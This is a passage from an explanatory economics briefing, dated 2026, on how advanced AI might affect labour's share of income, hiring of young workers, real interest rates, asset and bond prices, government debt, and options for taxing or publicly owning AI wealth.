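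Trammell cites some modern evidence for the last point. Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as the human-premium argument requires. Labour's share still fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

Nursing and teaching are a better guide to the size of the premium for human work than chess and concerts, from which few people earn a living. Spending on health care and education has grown as other things became cheaper, but until now patients and pupils had little alternative to humans. Restrepo doubts that they would insist on a human if they had the choice. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents surely wouldn't, though they might well want a person to sit with the child afterwards. If the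 premium covers that kind of care, labour could keep a substantial share of income for a long time. Trammell expects the taste for human work to slow the decline in labour's share, and he thinks wages may well rise even as that share shrinks.

### The warning of May 2026

In 2023 The Economist was mostly curious about how people would occupy themselves, but by May 2026 it was much more worried about what they would earn. In *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* it calls economists' prediction of plentiful work "less reassuring than it looks", because a market that finds a use for everyone does not guarantee good jobs or good pay. It warns that people could eventually become uneconomical, as horses did in the age of the car.

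The reasoning is close to Barnett's. As AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, people's wages buy less. The leader cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' share of peak electricity use in America will rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. So AI already competes with households for electricity, but the scarcity may not last, because power companies can build more plants, whereas the supply of land is fixed.

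The Economist says that the horse scenario is a long way off, if it ever comes, and that labour-market data show no evidence yet of AI destroying many jobs. But AI was taking on far harder coding tasks than people had predicted a year earlier. The more immediate danger is political. Perhaps 2m Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than are laid off in a typical month, yet resentment over those losses helped to elect Donald Trump. Office workers have more influence than those factory workers had, so the case for preparing early doesn't depend on mass unemployment.

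### What the data show

American workers' share of income in nonfarm businesses fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out what the self-employed earn. Real hourly compensation also fell, by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

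Most of the decline in labour's share happened too early for AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly at 54-57% since 2010. At least nine of the 13 percentage points lost since 1960 had therefore gone before ChatGPT existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the recent gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, *'I don't think there's a floor'*, 2026).

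AI could still have contributed to the latest fall in labour's share without replacing any workers, if it raised profits at the companies that sell chips and computing. Daco thinks AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate gains in fewer firms. But nobody has separated this effect from the other causes, and a record low is not by itself evidence that AI is automating work.

The employment of young workers is more suggestive. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5m-5m employees a month using records from ADP, a payroll company. They find no economy-wide loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI it grew by about 4%.

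Workers aged 22-25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That leaves employment in the exposed group 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap exists mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.

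Economists at Google instead blamed interest rates for the gap, Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. But they also list weaknesses in their own evidence. The gap shrinks when they allow for each occupation's education requirements, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

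Other research supports both findings. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that studies in America and Britain have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI. A 2026 study by Bick and colleagues found that adopting AI had not yet reduced overall employment in America or Europe, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. In November Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "relatively little displacement" so far, with signs that AI is replacing younger workers in some sectors, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

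Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay in the exposed jobs isn't falling, though it should be if AI were already capping wages. But employers may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries, in which case hiring would fall first. AI probably caused some of the 19% gap, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much.

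## What would explosive growth do to interest rates, asset prices and public finances?

Explosive growth would probably push real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) far above anything in modern experience. In *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* Curr says the obvious way to prepare for a world of worthless labour is to own capital, but rates that high make it hard to know which assets to own. Such rates could also ruin heavily indebted governments.

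### Why rates would rise

Firms would want to invest much more, first in data centres and power stations, and then in bigger factories and better infrastructure to serve a larger economy. In Epoch AI's model, the ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25trn. People would also want to save less. Most people save because they would rather spend $100 today and $100 tomorrow than $200 today and nothing tomorrow, but someone who expects to have $1,000 tomorrow has little reason to put aside any of today's $100. Interest rates would have to rise until enough people agreed to lend firms the money.

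Frank Ramsey, an early-20th-century economist, worked out the link between growth and interest rates:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth rate

Impatience is the return people want just for waiting a year, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly they want steady consumption. If γ is 2, a person whose consumption rises by 1% values an extra dollar about 2% less. People who expect to consume 10% more next year therefore value a dollar next year about 20% less than a dollar now, so they will lend only if they earn about 20% plus the return they want for waiting. With impatience of 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% raises the real interest rate from 5% to 21%. Growth of 20-30% would raise it to 41-61%.

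### Shares, bonds, cash and land

Higher rates make future profits worth less today, while faster growth makes those profits larger. For a share whose dividend grows as fast as the economy:

price = dividend ÷ (real interest rate − growth rate)

In the example, the price falls from about 33 times the dividend (1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)) to about 9 times (1 ÷ (0.21 − 0.10)). Dividends would grow much faster, but the share price would need about 17 years to catch up with where it would have been at 2% growth.

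The result reverses if γ is below 1, because rates then rise by less than growth does. With γ at 0.9 and impatience at 2%, the same acceleration lifts the real rate from 3.8% to 11%, and the share price rises from 56 to 100 times the dividend. Economists disagree on γ. Curr reports that macroeconomists tend to think rates would rise faster than growth, while finance professors tend to think the opposite. So an investor who is right about AI could still lose a lot of money in the stockmarket, even without picking a company that AI destroys.

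Existing bonds would do worst. If the real rate rose from 5% to 21%, an inflation-linked bond whose only payment is due in 30 years would lose about 99% of its value.

Cash in the bank looks safer, because savers could earn the new higher rates. But Curr worries that central banks might not notice what was happening and keep rates too low, in which case inflation would erode the savings. Paul Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, criticises Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, for claiming that a coming AI productivity boom justifies cutting rates now, an argument that could lead to this mistake. By Ramsey's rule, an expected boom is a reason for higher real rates. The Fed has not followed the argument very far, since on December 1st 2026 markets fully expected it to raise rates the next week, according to Morningstar's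 *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

High interest rates could hold down land prices, even though the supply of land is fixed and a superintelligence might need a lot of it for solar panels and data centres. The formula for shares applies to land too, with rent in place of the dividend. At a real rate of 21%, in an economy growing at 10%, rents would have to grow by 18% a year to keep land at 33 times rent. Homeowners would suffer too. Curr imagines refinancing a mortgage at 30%, which would mean paying $90,000 a year in interest on a $300,000 loan.

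### What bond markets imply about AGI

If Ramsey's rule holds, long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect explosive growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.)

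*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) considers both AI that raises world growth above 30% a year and AI that kills everyone. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, which would push up interest rates. In Ramsey's rule, a 5% annual chance of extinction has the same effect on interest rates as adding five percentage points to the rate at which people discount the future. Abundance might raise share prices while a risk of extinction would lower them, so they are a worse guide than interest rates to whether investors expect such AI.

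Chow and his co-authors also tested the link between growth and interest rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from America, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. Earlier studies, which mostly had poorer measures of real rates, had found a weak or even negative link. But none of the countries in the new study has ever expected growth of 30%, so the evidence covers only a small part of the relevant range.

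Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, and futures in which everyone is rich add almost nothing to it. If investors saw a 20% chance of growth jumping to 10% and an 80% chance of it staying at 2%, someone who bought the 30-year bond above and held it to the end would earn 5.8% a year instead of 5%. Even a 50% chance would raise that yield only to 7.4%. Basil Halperin told Curr that markets "are not forecasting it with high probability".

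Markets may be wrong, as Curr acknowledges at the end of the briefing. Professional investors have no special knowledge of AI, and even forecasters who followed it closely were repeatedly surprised. The few investors who know better would also find it hard to correct prices. A bet against long bonds pays off only once other investors change their minds, which may take years. In the most extreme cases, everyone would be rich or dead by then, so the winnings would be of little use.

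### Yields fall when new models come out

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi study how yields change when news about AI arrives, which avoids having to say what level of rates to expect. Curr cited the first draft of their study, from July 2025. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) found that yields on American government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, though Ramsey's rule suggests that progress in AI should raise them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (July 2026 version), Andrews and Farboodi doubled the sample and changed their interpretation.

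| | July 2025 draft | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15, in 2023-24 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| AI labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek | The same, without DeepSeek |
| Average fall in yields | Just over 0.12 percentage points | Over 0.1 points at some maturities |
| Duration of the fall | At least three weeks after release | About six weeks after release |
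| Interpretation | Investors came to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of extreme outcomes | Investors take transformative AI seriously, but may expect faster or slower growth |

To test whether the falls were coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with changes in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls as large as the real ones rarely occurred by chance. Over 30 days, the result for all releases together was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the number of bonds tested.

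The most important addition is a way to separate good news from bad. Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, brought forward their expected arrival date for a general AI around 17 of the releases and pushed it back around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved closer. This makes it much harder to argue, as one still could in 2025, that yields fell because the new models disappointed investors.

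The simplest economic model, in which one average person owns everything, implies that with γ at 2, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Investors seem very unlikely to have become that pessimistic about growth while AI was improving so fast. Andrews and Farboodi also think the model's assumptions are implausible, and they consider several alternatives.

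"AGI Could Lower Interest Rates", a 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, drops the assumption that one average person can represent everyone. As Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains, workers who live on wages and can buy only safe assets save heavily when they expect AGI. Their extra saving pushes the safe interest rate down even though the economy is booming. According to the abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the additional return that investors earn on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

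Maresca had earlier reached the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people race to acquire wealth because it will determine their claim on AI's future earnings, and one-year interest rates rise to 10-16% before the technology arrives. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Where an economy falls within that range depends largely on whether ordinary workers can buy a stake in AI.

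Two other explanations don't depend on workers' fears. AI might enrich people who already save most of their income, which would increase the supply of savings. Or faster growth might improve America's public finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for the second explanation, because the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, nonetheless treats better public finances as one reason AI could lower rates. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds instead of a series of short-term ones.

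Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a separate objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of today's goods, people would soon value an extra dollar much less. If it brings goods that don't exist yet, such as cures for ageing, people have a reason to save, and rates need not rise so much.

### Where yields stand in late 2026

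Real yields have risen a good deal but remain far below those in the worked example. In May 2023 the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used as evidence against AGI arriving soon. By August 2026 the yield on America's 30-year inflation-linked bonds had passed 3%, close to its highest since the financial crisis of 2008, according to JRJ, a Chinese financial-news site. On November 23rd the ordinary 30-year bond yielded 5.295%, down from a peak of 5.664% in October (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). If investors still expected inflation of about 2.4%, as they did in August, the real yield that day was about 2.9%.

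Higher growth expectations could explain some of the rise in real yields without implying explosive growth. The real yield at auctions of ten-year inflation-linked bonds rose from 1.843% in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*) to 2.438% in July 2026 (Tipswatch, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). With γ at 2, an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in investors' forecasts of annual growth would account for all of that rise.

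But there are other candidates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that AI companies and governments are both selling more bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued nearly $220bn by mid-August, against $108bn in all of 2025. This borrowing is a small-scale version of the race to invest that Curr describes, and it raises rates whether or not the investments pay off. America's budget deficit is far larger, at about $1.9trn, or 6% of GDP.

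The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the deficit for high yields, because government borrowing is high by historical standards and corporate borrowing isn't. In November, after AI shares had fallen sharply, Brooks argued that yields should have dropped too if the AI boom were holding them up, yet they barely moved (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026). One week is weak evidence, though. Three weeks earlier, on October 15th, the ten-year yield had fallen by 0.09 percentage points during a scare about AI, despite bad news on inflation (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). The deficit looks like the larger cause, but AI companies' borrowing probably pushes yields up too.

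### Government debt

Growth makes debt easier to carry, and higher interest rates make it harder. To keep its debt steady relative to GDP, a government needs a budget surplus, before interest payments, of roughly:

debt as a share of GDP × (real interest rate − growth rate)

The gap between the interest rate and growth, which also sets share prices, determines the surplus before interest that a government needs to keep its debt steady relative to GDP. If debt equals 100% of GDP, moving from 2% growth and a 5% interest rate to 10% growth and a 21% rate raises that surplus from about 3% of GDP to 11%. The cost would rise gradually, because governments pay the old rate on existing bonds until they mature. In the meantime, growth would shrink the debt relative to GDP.

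Curr worries more about countries that miss the boom but borrow from the same global investors. With 2% growth and a 21% interest rate, they would need a surplus of 19% of GDP, which no democracy could plausibly sustain. Even a booming country would face a political problem, because it would be paying huge sums to wealthy bondholders just as people who had lost their jobs were asking for help. The problem disappears in Maresca's low-rate economy, where 11% growth and a zero interest rate would shrink debt by a tenth a year relative to GDP even if the government ran no surplus.

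### What governments could tax

In a typical country in the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, taxes on labour bring in about half of tax revenue and taxes on consumption another 30%, according to *How to share the AI windfall*. If labour's share of income halved and tax rates stayed the same, the country's tax revenue would fall by about a quarter as a share of GDP. America would lose more, because it has no national consumption tax.

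The collapse in the tax base that the Free exchange columnist describes depends on how fast the economy grows. With enough growth, wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, and governments would then collect more tax from workers. The risk to revenue is greatest if AI shifts income to owners of capital without producing much growth, a possibility that gets less attention than explosive growth.

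The column and the same week's leader, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, consider most of the possible replacements, each of which has a serious drawback.

| Tax | Case for it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | AI's owners would still buy things, so revenue would hold up | The rich save much of their income, so the tax takes a larger share from the poor unless the state hands the money back |
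| Tax on capital income | Most of this income goes to the rich | It discourages the saving and investment that growth depends on |
| Tax on rents, such as excess profits or land values | It takes income that owners would get without any extra effort or investment | Excess profits are hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky bet that paid off |
| Robot tax | It falls on the machines that replace workers | It discourages automation and so slows growth |
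| Token tax, on the text that passes through AI models | It is a consumption tax aimed at AI | It makes useful and wasteful uses of AI dearer alike |
| Inheritance tax | It stops a capital-owning elite from becoming permanent | It raises little until the owners die |

The leader firmly supports taxes on rents and inheritance. It rejects measures that would slow AI, among which it counts higher taxes on capital. The columnist is more open to capital taxes, accepting some damage to growth in exchange for redistribution. Taxing rents is better where it works, because it avoids that trade-off. But taxes on land and natural resources could not raise enough alone. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so unless that share rose a great deal, most of the money would have to come from excess profits, the hardest rents to identify.

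The leader also calls for wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay workers lose when they move to a worse job, and Danish-style help with finding and training for new work. These policies can work only if there are jobs to move to. The Economist concedes that in an economy run entirely by AI, people would need "help surviving, not adjusting".

### Owning a share of AI

Governments could also give citizens a stake in AI companies, directly or through a public fund. The columnist argues that this is similar in principle to a well-designed corporation tax, though it sounds much more radical. Suppose a firm spends $100 on a data centre and can deduct the whole cost from its taxable profit at once. At a tax rate of 20% it saves $20, so the government has in effect paid a fifth of the cost. The government then collects a fifth of what the data centre earns. A shareholder who put in $20 for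 a fifth of the project would be in the same position.

In practice, a tax collects from whichever companies succeed, while a government that buys shares has to guess which will. But multinational companies are good at shifting profits to low-tax countries, and a shareholder gets paid wherever the profits appear. Shares are also easier for voters to see, which is why The Economist says in its leader that some public ownership may suit America. Countries without AI giants would have to rely on taxes.

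The columnist is reassured that many workers already own shares through their pensions. The Economist's June article on sharing AI riches gives reason to be less reassured, since the top 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half only 2.5%. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI wrote except for the preface, makes another argument for redistribution. People would like to insure themselves against AI by owning it, but much of AI's capital is private and they can't buy it, so government transfers could replace the missing insurance.

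The June article mainly considers ways to get shares into public hands, and it finds problems with all of them. Sam Altman has suggested that AI companies donate shares, but new shares dilute existing investors, who may object. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off tax of 50% of AI firms' value, paid in shares. This would raise much more, but it looks like expropriation and could deter future investment. If the government bought shares instead, taxpayers would risk overpaying for companies that still lose money. Any of these would also make the government an owner of companies it is supposed to regulate. The Economist prefers a public fund that owns the whole stockmarket, financed by taxes on AI profits or compulsory contributions of shares.

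The sums are also small. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the fund 3% of their shares, it would be worth about $140bn after a decade and could pay each American about $20 a year. An annual levy of 0.2% on the market value of AI labs, chipmakers and cloud companies would raise about $40bn, or roughly $120 per American. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $100trn to give every American $12,000 a year. An explosively growing economy could produce that much wealth, but the state would have to own or tax a large part of it.
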